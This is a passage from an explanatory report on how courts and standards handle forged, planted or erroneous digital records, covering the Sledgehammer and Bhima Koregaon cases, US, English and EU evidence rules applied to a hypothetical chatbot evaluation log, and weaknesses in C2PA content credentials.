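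Supporters of the prosecution suggested that officers had updated an older plan. That would explain the later company names, but not how the updates got onto a disc that supposedly nobody had touched since 2003. If somebody wrote the disc after 2006, its dates were false, and those dates were the main reason to connect the files with 2003.

The trial court convicted despite this evidence. In June 2014 Turkey's Constitutional Court found that the defendants had not had a fair trial, partly because of how the courts had handled the digital evidence. At the retrial the prosecutor accepted that the digital files could not serve as evidence, and in March 2015 the court acquitted all 236 remaining defendants.

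### The Bhima Koregaon letters

The Indian case is unresolved. Violence broke out on 1 January 2018 at Bhima Koregaon, a village in the state of Maharashtra, during a gathering of Dalits, members of the lowest Hindu castes. Police later accused a group of activists, lawyers and academics of working with a banned Maoist party. Their evidence included letters on a laptop they had seized from the activist Rona Wilson on 17 April 2018. One was about assassinating the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

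Wilson's lawyers obtained a copy of the laptop's disk and gave it to Arsenal Consulting, the firm from the Sledgehammer case. In its first report, in February 2021, Arsenal found that an attacker had infected the laptop in June 2016 with NetWire, a commercial program for controlling a computer remotely. The attacker had access for the 22 months until the seizure and put at least ten incriminating letters in a hidden folder. Arsenal found no sign that anyone had opened them on the laptop. The letters also came from a newer version of Word than the one Wilson had installed. Later reports described more planted files, including some on a co-defendant's computer. If Arsenal is right, even a hash computed on the day of the seizure would have covered the planted letters along with everything else.

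The National Investigation Agency, which took over the case in 2020, rejects the finding. It says that it has other documents and witnesses, and that a government laboratory found no malware on the devices. It has also argued that a court should not consider the Arsenal report before trial because the report is not part of the prosecution's file. The defence commissioned Arsenal, which is a reason for some caution. But another examiner can look for the traces Arsenal described on the same disk image, so a court need not judge the experts by reputation alone. *The Washington Post* showed the first report to outside specialists, who considered its conclusions sound.

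One of the 16 people arrested, the 84-year-old Jesuit priest Stan Swamy, died in custody in July 2021. In January 2025 the Bombay High Court released Wilson and another defendant on bail after more than six years in jail. The trial court had not yet framed charges, which it must do before a trial can begin, and the prosecution had listed more than 300 witnesses. The High Court based its decision on the delay and did not rule on whether somebody had planted the letters.

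### Three ways for a false record to get in

The cases differ in who introduced the falsehood and when. A record is false at source if the process that makes it gets the facts wrong, as Horizon's counters did. A custodian can falsify evidence while properly in charge of it, as Dookhan did. An outsider can plant false evidence before investigators first hash or seal anything, as the Sledgehammer forgers did and as Arsenal says happened to Wilson.

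| Class | Case | Check that can catch it | Counterpart in an AI evaluation log |
|---|---|---|---|
| False at source | Horizon's bugs | Comparison with an independent record, such as a bank's or the customer's | The scoring program marks wrong answers as right |
| Falsified by the custodian | Dookhan; in effect, Horizon's remote entries under a subpostmaster's ID | Samples with known contents that the custodian cannot recognise; a second person who controls access | Staff enter scores for tests that they never ran |
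| Planted before the first hash | Sledgehammer; the Wilson letters, if Arsenal is right | Traces inside the files and on the device that do not fit the claimed history | Somebody adds invented transcripts to a results folder before an auditor collects it |

Horizon belongs in two rows because the classes describe how an entry became false, regardless of intent. Fujitsu's engineers were mostly trying to repair accounts, but an entry made under someone else's ID misleads a court just as much when the engineer meant well.

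Sealing records earlier helps more in some cases than in others. It would have limited the Sledgehammer forgers, who could not have obtained a trusted timestamp from 2003 for a file they made years later. A timestamp would have helped Wilson less, because the attacker had access to the laptop for 22 months and could have had the letters stamped as they arrived. Earlier sealing does almost nothing against errors at the source, such as the extra deliveries that Horizon Online's counters signed.

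## What courts require before admitting digital and machine-made evidence

Courts accepted Horizon's spreadsheets and Annie Dookhan's drug certificates partly because the records did come from Horizon and a state laboratory. Evidence law treats a record's authenticity and its accuracy as separate questions, which lawyers argue under separate rules. An invented lawsuit shows how those rules work in the US federal courts.

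Suppose a customer sues the developer of a medical chatbot, claiming that it recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine. The developer offers the log of a test it ran before releasing the chatbot. The chatbot answered 2,000 questions about medicines, and a second AI model, the grader, scored 1,990 of the answers as safe. The test software signed the log as soon as the run ended. The developer wants the jury to conclude that the chatbot was safe.

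### Showing that the log is genuine

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to produce enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party claims it is. The judge need only decide that a reasonable jury could believe the claim, and the jury may still reject it. Most other conditions for admitting evidence carry a stricter standard, under which the judge must find the necessary facts more likely than not. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, traces this stricter standard to a 1987 Supreme Court decision. Furman chairs the Committee, a group of judges and lawyers who draft changes to the rules. In May 2026 the Committee voted to propose adding the stricter standard to the text of Rule 104(a), which covers these preliminary decisions.

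An engineer's testimony that she ran the test and recognises the log would normally satisfy Rule 901, as would the signature together with evidence about who controlled the key. How much the developer has to prove depends on what it claims the log is. The signature comes close to proving that the file is the output of the developer's test software on 3 March. If the developer offers the file as a test of the version that the customer used, it also needs evidence that the tested version was the same.

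Since December 2017, the developer has been able to submit a written certificate instead of calling the engineer to testify. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify that a record came from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for data copied from a device or file, and the signer usually confirms that the copy's hash matches the original's. The developer could use one certificate for the log and another for the copy it gives the court. It must notify the customer in advance and let them inspect the material.

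According to the Committee's notes on the two rules, these certificates can establish only that an item is authentic. The other side may still object that the item is hearsay, is irrelevant or, in a criminal case, breaches the right to confront witnesses. In the Committee's example of a spreadsheet, certification shows that the output came from the computer, but "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

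In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court repeated that gaps in the chain of custody normally affect the weight of evidence, not its admissibility. Prosecutors can therefore choose which links to prove, and the defence can point out the others to the jury. Judges tend to want a fuller chain for things that are easy to swap or contaminate, such as drugs. If the chatbot's log had sat unsigned on a shared server for two months, the judge would probably still admit it, as long as somebody could identify it. The customer's lawyer could ask who had access to the server then.

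### Hearsay and business records

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it states is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The federal definition covers only statements by people. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a map pin and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay, because no person had asserted anything. Furman notes that the hearsay rule fits AI output poorly, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

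On this approach, neither the chatbot's answers nor the grader's scores are hearsay. But the log may also contain statements by people. Suppose an employee added the comment "All ten failures reviewed, none serious". If the developer offers that comment to prove that the failures were minor, it is hearsay and stays out unless an exception applies. The rules exempt an opposing party's statements, so the customer could use an employee's comment that the failures looked serious against the developer.

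The most likely exception to the hearsay rule is Rule 803(6), on business records. Somebody with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the events it describes. The organisation must have made and kept such records as a regular part of its activity. The judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. These conditions resemble Duranti's account of a reliable record.

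A developer that runs the same test before every release has a good argument that the results are business records. That argument is much weaker if it ran the test only after a customer sued. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered its driver's account of an accident, taken two days afterwards. The Supreme Court refused to treat the account as a record made in the regular course of business because its main use was in litigation, not in running a railway.

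### Live witnesses in criminal cases

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. This right does not apply in the customer's civil suit, but it would if prosecutors charged one of the developer's executives with fraud for calling the chatbot safe. Suppose a government laboratory tested the chatbot for that trial and certified that 300 of its 2,000 answers were dangerous.

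Under *Melendez-Diaz*, the laboratory's analyst would probably have to testify. In that case, prosecutors had proved that a substance was cocaine by producing sworn certificates, without calling the analysts who signed them. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the analysts were witnesses and that the defendant had a right to cross-examine them. This applied even though the certificates were routine, because the laboratory had made them for use at trial. The Court added that a clerk may certify that a copy of an existing record is correct, but may not create a record just to provide evidence against a defendant. That distinction could allow hash certificates under Rule 902(14), but not a certificate that the chatbot is dangerous.

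Prosecutors cannot easily avoid this by sending a different expert. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert may not pass on an absent analyst's statements to the jury as the basis for an opinion. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether the expert may still rely on the analyst's report without disclosing it, and that most seem to think not. But several appeals courts have held that data a machine produces by itself is not a witness's statement, so the jury might see the chatbot's 2,000 answers without hearing from the analyst.

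Cross-examination is a limited protection against false records. The certificates in *Melendez-Diaz* came from the same Boston laboratory where Dookhan later worked. The Court's majority wrote that confrontation would help weed out both fraudulent and incompetent analysts. Dookhan testified at trials after that decision, but cross-examination did not expose her.

### From a score to an opinion that the chatbot is safe

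The developer needs someone to explain why the answers and scores in the log show that the chatbot was safe. That explanation is expert evidence, so Rule 702 applies. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has made clear that the developer must show that the opinion more likely than not meets four requirements. It must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Judges also use the Supreme Court's questions from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), such as whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is.

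The signed log is more likely to fail this test than the others. The customer's lawyer could ask how often the grader's scores agree with doctors' scores. If the grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the true number of failures may be nearer 20 than 10. The lawyer could also point out that the evaluation used single questions, while the customer had chatted for an hour before asking about the dose. The signature would not resolve either objection, so the judge could find the log authentic and still refuse to let the expert call the chatbot safe.

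The developer might therefore prefer to do without an expert. The employee who started the test could tell the jury that the chatbot scored 99.5%, or the developer could submit the scores with a Rule 902(13) certificate. Furman acknowledges that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to AI output introduced in either of these ways, for example through a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. The main check on the grader's accuracy might then be a different rule, which courts rarely use.

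### The authentication rule that asks for accuracy

Rule 901(b) lists ways to authenticate evidence, such as testimony from a witness who knows the item. Most of them help to identify a particular document, recording or image. Rule 901(b)(9) instead concerns the process that generated the item. It lets a party authenticate a result by describing the process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result".

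The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried argues that this provision is in the wrong place and that the Committee should repeal it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s 2026 online edition, describes his argument as mainly about the standard of proof. Rule 702 makes the judge decide questions such as whether a process works on the balance of probabilities. Because Rule 901(b)(9) is part of the authentication rule, a party only has to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the process is accurate. The output of a weak AI tool could be admitted on that basis.

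Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the Committee's proposals as its Reporter, agreed in an October 2025 memorandum that the provision confuses authenticity with reliability, and called it "problematic". But he advised against considering repeal at that point, because parties might still need the provision for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines. The Committee took his advice the following month.

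The essay tests Capra's worry by looking at how courts have used the provision. Its search found 19 federal opinions on authentication under Rule 901(b)(9) from January 2020 to 1 April 2026, twelve in civil cases and seven in criminal cases. The party offering the evidence had relied on the provision in only two. In ten of the other 17, the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Thirteen opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, which could often authenticate the evidence instead. Almost all the opinions involved fairly complex electronics, such as phones, computers and satellite positioning, and none involved Capra's examples of scales and blood pressure machines.

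These results suggest that repeal would disrupt little, but 19 opinions are weak evidence for that. Parties often agree that a reading from a scale is authentic, so no judge writes an opinion about it. The essay notes that people may still use the provision for simple machines, even though none appear in its sample.

The opinions are better evidence of the confusion that Imwinkelried describes. A court in Mississippi held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. When a court in Louisiana considered Google Earth screenshots of a roof, it relied on an appeals court's earlier view that a party would have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy". Yet the only question at that stage was whether the images really were Google Earth screenshots.

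So a judge who takes the words "accurate result" literally may exclude a genuine record because nobody has proved that its contents are right, and the same words may lead another judge to admit a dubious AI score on light evidence of accuracy. The phrase also appears in the certificate rule, 902(13), so the developer's engineer would have to certify that the test system is accurate, even though the certificate is supposed to settle only authenticity. Moving accuracy to a separate rule with a stricter standard would be cleaner, and the Committee has tried to draft one for AI.

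### Draft Rule 707 on AI evidence

The Committee published its first draft of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if it would count as expert opinion had a person given it. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. The Committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

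Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought the rule was premature because they saw no problem yet to solve. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some commenters thought an expert should always be necessary, while others wanted to let a party rely on unbiased validation tests instead.

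In May 2026 the Committee compromised on a revised draft that covers only the products of artificial intelligence. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

Under this version, the developer could not get the grader's scores admitted through the employee who started the test. The scores are judgements about whether medical answers are safe, which would be expert opinion if a doctor gave them. The rule probably does not cover the chatbot's own answers, because the developer would offer them as examples of how the chatbot behaved, not as correct medical opinions.

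The draft committee note lists matters for the judge to consider. Several apply to an evaluation log, including whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. The judge would also consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the other side has access to it. If nobody can explain how the AI reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable, though validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome that problem. The developer would therefore want a study in which doctors scored a sample of the same answers without seeing the grader's scores.

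The Committee accepts that a party could use an expert to persuade the judge to admit the scores and then present them to the jury without expert testimony, leaving the customer's lawyer nobody to cross-examine. It suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

The Committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment yet. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Committee did not advance Rule 707 to the Standing Committee, which reviews its proposals before they go further. Furman's report for the Standing Committee's meeting on 3 and 4 June listed AI as an information item that required no approval. The Committee planned to hear from technology experts in the autumn before deciding whether the rule was necessary.

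The Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026. Beforehand, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, submitted *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, which treats the need for both AI drafts as an open question. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and how to define AI. If the Committee does go ahead, Rule 707 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay.

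### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

Rule 707 is for evidence that a party admits came from AI. The Committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence that the other side calls an AI fabrication. The challenger would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated all or part of the item. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a stricter standard than Rule 901 normally sets. Testimony from a sincere witness who recognised a voice or a scene would not ordinarily be enough at that stage, because a good deepfake could deceive the witness too.

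Capra told the Committee about two cases in which he thought the draft would have changed the result. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake that had not been sufficiently authenticated, and a dissenting judge objected that the majority was making parties prove in every case that their evidence was not fake. A federal court in Virginia, by contrast, accepted a witness's word that a video was authentic, despite a credible challenge.

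The Committee has nevertheless decided to keep the draft in reserve, mainly because such disputes are rare. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 of them (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82% said they would require some initial evidence before looking into such a claim, and a narrow majority favoured amending the rules. The survey counted challenges, so it would miss any fake that nobody noticed. OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for US courts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

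The US Justice Department opposes publishing the draft now. It argues that prosecutors and judges have dealt with edited photographs for years under the existing rules. One Committee member added that knowingly offering a deepfake is a crime, which should deter most litigants. Talk of deepfakes may also lead jurors to distrust genuine recordings, an effect known as the liar's dividend. The Committee thinks judges can already control this. In 2019 an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because the demonstration had no link to the messages in the case.

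The draft would help the chatbot's customer only if the suspected fakes were made with generative AI. Suppose the customer finds evidence that the developer used a language model to invent 500 of the answers in the log. The developer would then have to prove on the balance of probabilities that the log is authentic, and a trusted timestamp on each answer from the day of the test would help the developer do so. If an employee had invented the same answers by hand, the draft would not apply, and the developer would have to meet only the ordinary low standard. Capra defended limiting the draft to generative AI by arguing that other fakes are much easier to detect. That may be true of video, but it is doubtful for a text file of answers and scores.

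### England's presumption that computers work

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party in an English criminal trial could once use a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it only after showing that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly "at all material times", or that any fault could not have affected the document.

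The requirement was easier to meet than it sounds, because a certificate from someone responsible for running the computer could be enough. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, although the detective had no technical knowledge of the computer they were connected to.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that the section did not address the main causes of inaccuracy, since most computer errors are either obvious or come from someone entering wrong data. Compliance was also becoming harder as computers grew more complex and connected. A person who receives a printout from another company may know nothing about the machine that produced it. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000,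 while the Post Office was still introducing Horizon in its branches.

Since then the courts have relied on an older presumption that a machine was in working order unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. Defendants have difficulty getting the evidence because the prosecution or its supplier usually holds the fault records, as happened with Horizon. Parliament added one safeguard in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. If a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the party using it must prove that the information was accurate. This would help if someone mistyped an entry, but not if the program duplicated a correct one.

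The main argument against restoring the old requirement is that nobody could prove every computer sound. An ordinary theft case might involve a till receipt, a bank record and phone location data. Each item passes through systems owned by companies with no part in the case, and a strict rule would make the prosecution find a witness for every system, even if nobody suspected an error. Testing cannot show that a large program has no faults, so an honest witness could say at most that they knew of none that mattered. The burden would also fall on defendants who wanted to use phone records to prove an alibi.

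Section 69 probably would not have protected the subpostmasters, because Fujitsu's staff were willing to sign statements of the kind it required. When the Fujitsu analyst Andy Dunks vouched for Horizon in 2019, he was still using the section's language two decades after its repeal.

The argument is much weaker against a narrower duty to disclose known faults when the other side disputes a record. Fujitsu could hand over its internal fault reports without proving that Horizon was free of bugs, and those reports helped the subpostmasters far more than any certificate. In the chatbot case, an equivalent duty would cover the grader's known errors and any test runs that crashed or that staff discarded.

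In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry suggested separating evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. An evaluation log would contain both kinds, because the chatbot's answers are recordings and the grader's scores are generated by software.

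### What EU law presumes about seals, timestamps and ledgers

The European Union's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, creates legal presumptions about some sealed and timestamped records. The seal or timestamp must come from a "qualified" service, whose provider meets set requirements and is supervised by a national authority. A qualified electronic seal, the equivalent of a signature for a company or other organisation, carries a presumption that the data is intact and that its stated origin is correct. A qualified timestamp carries a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data attached to it is intact.

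A 2024 amending regulation added electronic ledgers, which are sequences of records that a provider protects against later changes. Courts must presume that records in a qualified ledger are intact and that their chronological order is unique and accurate. Non-qualified seals, timestamps and ledgers get no such presumption, but a court cannot refuse them as evidence solely because they are non-qualified or electronic.

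If the chatbot case came before a court in an EU country and the log had a qualified seal and timestamp, the court would presume that the log came from the developer, existed at the stated time and had not changed since. The customer would have to produce evidence to dispute any of this. The developer would still have to persuade the court that the grader's scores were right. If the developer had entered its test runs in a qualified ledger, the court would also presume that they were in the correct order, but not that the ledger was complete.

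## What a valid content credential shows about a media file

A content credential is a signed record of how people and software made and edited a media file, usually stored inside the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, publishes the format. It draws on earlier projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, and AI image generators now attach credentials to their output. By 14 May 2026, C2PA listed 54 products from 31 companies as conforming to the standard, according to its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

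### From the camera to the signature

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports content credentials. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, describes what the camera's software must do next (C2PA, 2026). Version 2.4 followed in April.

The software first assembles assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the location or a thumbnail. Every new picture needs at least two, including a list of actions that must record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. C2PA's implementation guidance also calls for a source type, which distinguishes a camera's picture from an AI generator's.

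The other compulsory assertion, the hard binding, contains a hash of the file. The credential will go into the same file but isn't finished when the software computes the hash, so the software skips the space for it, known as an exclusion range, and hashes the rest. It may also skip other parts, such as the ordinary metadata where cameras store their settings and location.

Next, the software writes the claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with the camera's private key. The assertions, the claim and the signature make up the manifest. If somebody repaints the water in the picture, the hash in the hard binding no longer matches the file. If they replace that hash, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they update that hash too, the signature is no longer valid. To sign the changed claim, they would need the camera's key or another key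 that the viewer trusts.

C2PA permits several kinds of signing key. Two of them use 256-bit elliptic curves, which Valsorda suspects are no longer secure. The others include RSA and larger curves, so signers could switch without waiting for a new format.

### Who vouches for each statement

A claim can have two lists of assertions. The signer vouches for everything on the "created" list. The "gathered" list is for assertions from elsewhere, such as a caption the photographer typed. The signature protects both lists against later changes, but C2PA does not attribute gathered assertions to the signer.

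| Statement about the picture | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| This camera captured the picture (created assertion) | The signer, so in effect the camera's maker |
| The photographer's caption (gathered assertion) | Not the signer, although the signature would reveal a later change |
| The location, in ordinary metadata that the hash covers | Not the signer, although the hash would reveal a later change |
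| The location, in ordinary metadata that the hash skips | Nobody, and anyone can change it without breaking the hash |
| The signature existed by 15:10 (trusted timestamp) | The time-stamping authority |
| Somebody cropped the picture (created assertion in a later manifest) | The later signer, so in effect the editing program's maker |

The signer is normally a piece of hardware or software, not the photographer. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, C2PA has reserved its Trust List for certificates that identify hardware and software. The list contains the certification authorities that programs for checking credentials, called validators, should recognise. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, Goedecke counted 26 certificates on the list in July 2026. A camera's certificate also records a security level, which depends partly on how well the camera protects its key.

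If the camera is online, its software can obtain a trusted timestamp for the finished signature. An offline camera can record the time from its own clock, but no outside party confirms that time. Other software can add a trusted timestamp later if the certificate has not expired. Without a trusted timestamp, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires.

### Edits and the validator's verdict

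Suppose the photographer crops the picture in an editing program that supports credentials. The program checks the camera's manifest and records the result. It then adds a second manifest, signed with its own key, that lists the original picture as an "ingredient".

Cropping changes the file, so the hash in the camera's manifest no longer matches it. A newspaper that receives the cropped picture can compare only the newest manifest's hash with the file. It can still check the camera's signature on the older manifest, but it has to trust the editing program's record that the cropped picture came from the original. If a corrupted program replaced the whole picture and recorded a crop, the newspaper's signature and hash checks would all still pass.

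The history can also have gaps. An editor may remove some earlier assertions, for example to hide where a source lives, but must leave a record of the removal and may not remove the list of actions. A step also goes unrecorded if someone uses a program without credentials for it. In a paper answering common criticisms, C2PA (2025) argues that people can still trust such a file based on its latest signer. This seems too generous unless that signer knows what happened in the gap. Version 2.3 recommends that software declare whether its list of actions is complete.

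A validator can give a manifest one of three grades. "Well-formed" means its structure follows the rules. "Valid" also requires a correct signature, made while the certificate was in date, and no finding that the certificate had been revoked. "Trusted" also requires the certificate to lead back to an authority on a trust list. The difference between "valid" and "trusted" matters because anyone can create their own certificate and sign with it. Goedecke downloaded a forged picture that the researcher Neal Krawetz had signed this way, and the checker reported that the signature came from an untrusted source.

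None of the grades shows whether the provenance data is true. In its 2025 paper, C2PA wrote that credentials do not provide judgements about whether provenance data is "true". Its specification leaves viewers to decide that, using the signer's identity and whatever else they know. C2PA also defines "authenticity" narrowly, as covering facts that a validator can confirm nobody has tampered with. This is closer to integrity than to what a court means by authenticity. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

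### Photographing a screen

Now suppose the street never flooded. Somebody asks an AI image generator for a picture of it under a metre of water, displays the result on a good monitor and photographs the monitor with the same camera. The AI image may have had a credential stating that a model generated it, but the camera captures only the light from the screen, so the new file doesn't include that credential.

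The camera's software handles this picture as it handled the picture of the real flood. A validator finds that the hash matches the file, the signature matches the camera's key, the certificate leads to the Trust List and the timestamp comes from a recognised authority, so it grades the manifest "Trusted". The camera's assertions are true, because this camera did take this picture. If the forger takes the monitor to the street, the recorded location is also correct.

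The file is an authentic photograph of a monitor. Someone who sees the credential and the name of a well-known camera will probably take it for an authentic photograph of a flood, although the manifest contains no claim that a flood happened.

Goedecke thinks a forger would need some care to make such a photograph look real. Camera makers could make it harder by including depth maps, for which C2PA has a standard assertion. A monitor would appear in the depth map as a flat surface, where a real street would recede into the distance. However, a flat depth map would not prove fraud, because people also photograph posters, paintings and documents for honest reasons. The forger could also avoid AI by photographing a real flood in another town and adding a false caption.

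Getting a misleading credential for text or a spreadsheet takes even less effort. Goedecke points out that someone can ask ChatGPT for a spreadsheet, copy the contents into a new file and save it, and the new file's credential would describe it as made by a person.

### The Nikon Z6 III

In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a camera owner, got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it had not taken. His account appeared in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). He had two Z6 III cameras and had enabled content credentials on only one.

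Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes the test. Horshack used the camera without credentials to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He moved the memory card to the other camera and selected that picture as the first half of a double exposure. He took the second half with the lens cap on, so it added nothing visible. The second camera signed the combined picture, which looked the same as the original. The online checking tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe project behind part of C2PA, passed it as genuine.

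Horshack predicted that the camera would also sign AI images, and he soon demonstrated that it did. He wrote a program that converted any image into Nikon's raw file format and inserted it into a real camera file that had no credentials. Then he repeated the double exposure. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) showed the result, an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, with a signature from the Z6 III that passed validation.

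The double-exposure feature accepted any Z6 III raw file on the card, and the camera then signed the result as its own picture, so he did not need to steal the camera's key or break its cryptography. Nikon could have prevented this by not signing double exposures, or by listing the first exposure as an ingredient of unknown origin, which the C2PA format allows. The credential on the pug image wrongly attributed it to the camera, but the one on the photo of the monitor contains no false statement for Nikon or any other maker to correct.

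Nikon said it had "temporarily suspended" the service, RedShark News reported. Nikon then told users it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. The revocation affected honest photographers too. Meanwhile, other checking sites continued to accept the forged images, as heise online's *Photo news* noted.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, they ran two validators from C2PA's conforming list on an AI image that Horshack had signed with the camera. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation.

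Even a validator that checks for revocation might accept a forgery from September. Under C2PA's security guidance, validators can continue to accept a manifest after the signer's certificate has expired or been revoked. They could therefore accept a forgery with a trusted timestamp from before the revocation, along with the genuine pictures, unless the revocation also covered earlier signatures.

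### The security analysis of April 2026

Besides testing the Nikon picture, Golaszewski and ten colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme. They also carried out what they call the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols, modelling the protocols mathematically to see what an attacker could do.

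They found only two security goals in the C2PA specification. A validator should detect changes to the credential and to the parts of the file that the hash covers. They argue that a trustworthy scheme needs three more. The camera and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators using the same rules and trust lists should reach the same verdict, and a validator should detect a change to any part of the file. They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five goals.

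That conclusion is harsher than the individual findings suggest. C2PA's own two goals fail mainly because a validator may accept a signature from a stolen key. Most of the other attacks defeat the three goals the authors added. Krawetz, one of the authors, is a prominent critic of C2PA. But anyone can repeat most of their demonstrations with an altered file and a public checking tool, so their case depends little on who made it.

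C2PA does not require validators to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, so a manifest can be "Valid" without that check. Under C2PA's preferred method, the signer gets the certificate's revocation status from the authority just before signing and stores it in the file. Viewers can then check the file offline, but the stored status cannot reflect a key theft discovered later.

C2PA also forbids signers from using complete lists of revoked certificates, on the grounds that these are large and slow to download. Golaszewski and colleagues want revocation checks to be mandatory and argue that complete lists are better for privacy, because someone who downloads the whole list doesn't reveal to the authority which certificate they are checking.

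The timestamp in a content credential covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. An honest timestamping authority stamps only the current time, so the replacement would usually make a picture look newer than it is. A photograph of last year's flood could appear to date from this week if the camera's certificate had not expired. When Golaszewski and colleagues altered the timestamp on an image, validators showed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. The researchers propose also putting evidence of the time inside the signed data.

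Validators disagreed about the Nikon image and sometimes also about whether AI had generated a picture. One reported cause is that manifests did not state which version of the specification they followed. Version 2.3 lets signers add the version number but doesn't require it, and validators may ignore it.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro, a phone on the conforming list, stored a photograph's GPS location in a part of the file that the hash did not cover. When researchers changed the location, Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location. C2PA can answer that the signer never vouched for the location, because it was not in a created assertion, but a viewer who sees a map beside a verified photograph has no easy way to know that.

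C2PA allows such gaps partly so that people can remove private details later. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest using additional signatures for this instead. Version 2.3 advises signers to include ordinary metadata in the hash where possible and to put details they can vouch for in a created assertion.

A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later because its signing certificate had expired, although nobody had changed the file. Such failures matter for election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months. C2PA's 2025 paper recommends trusted timestamps to keep a credential valid after the certificate expires. This would probably work, but timestamps are only encouraged in the specification, and an archive that notices the problem after the certificate has expired can no longer fix it this way.

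The researchers found that C2PA's conformance programme certified products largely on the basis of companies' own reports, without examining source code, and set no security requirements for validators. C2PA describes the programme as an independent sign that a product works correctly and meets a minimum standard of security. Conforming validators gave contradictory verdicts, which supports the researchers' view of the programme, at least as it stood when they tested it.

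### C2PA's replies and version 2.3

In a 2025 paper published before this analysis, C2PA addressed some of the same complaints. It defended the use of ordinary certificates by pointing out that web browsers and signed PDFs have relied on them for decades. It also argued that a camera or validator that breaks the specification's rules doesn't show that the rules are wrong, and that the conformance programme exists to find such products.

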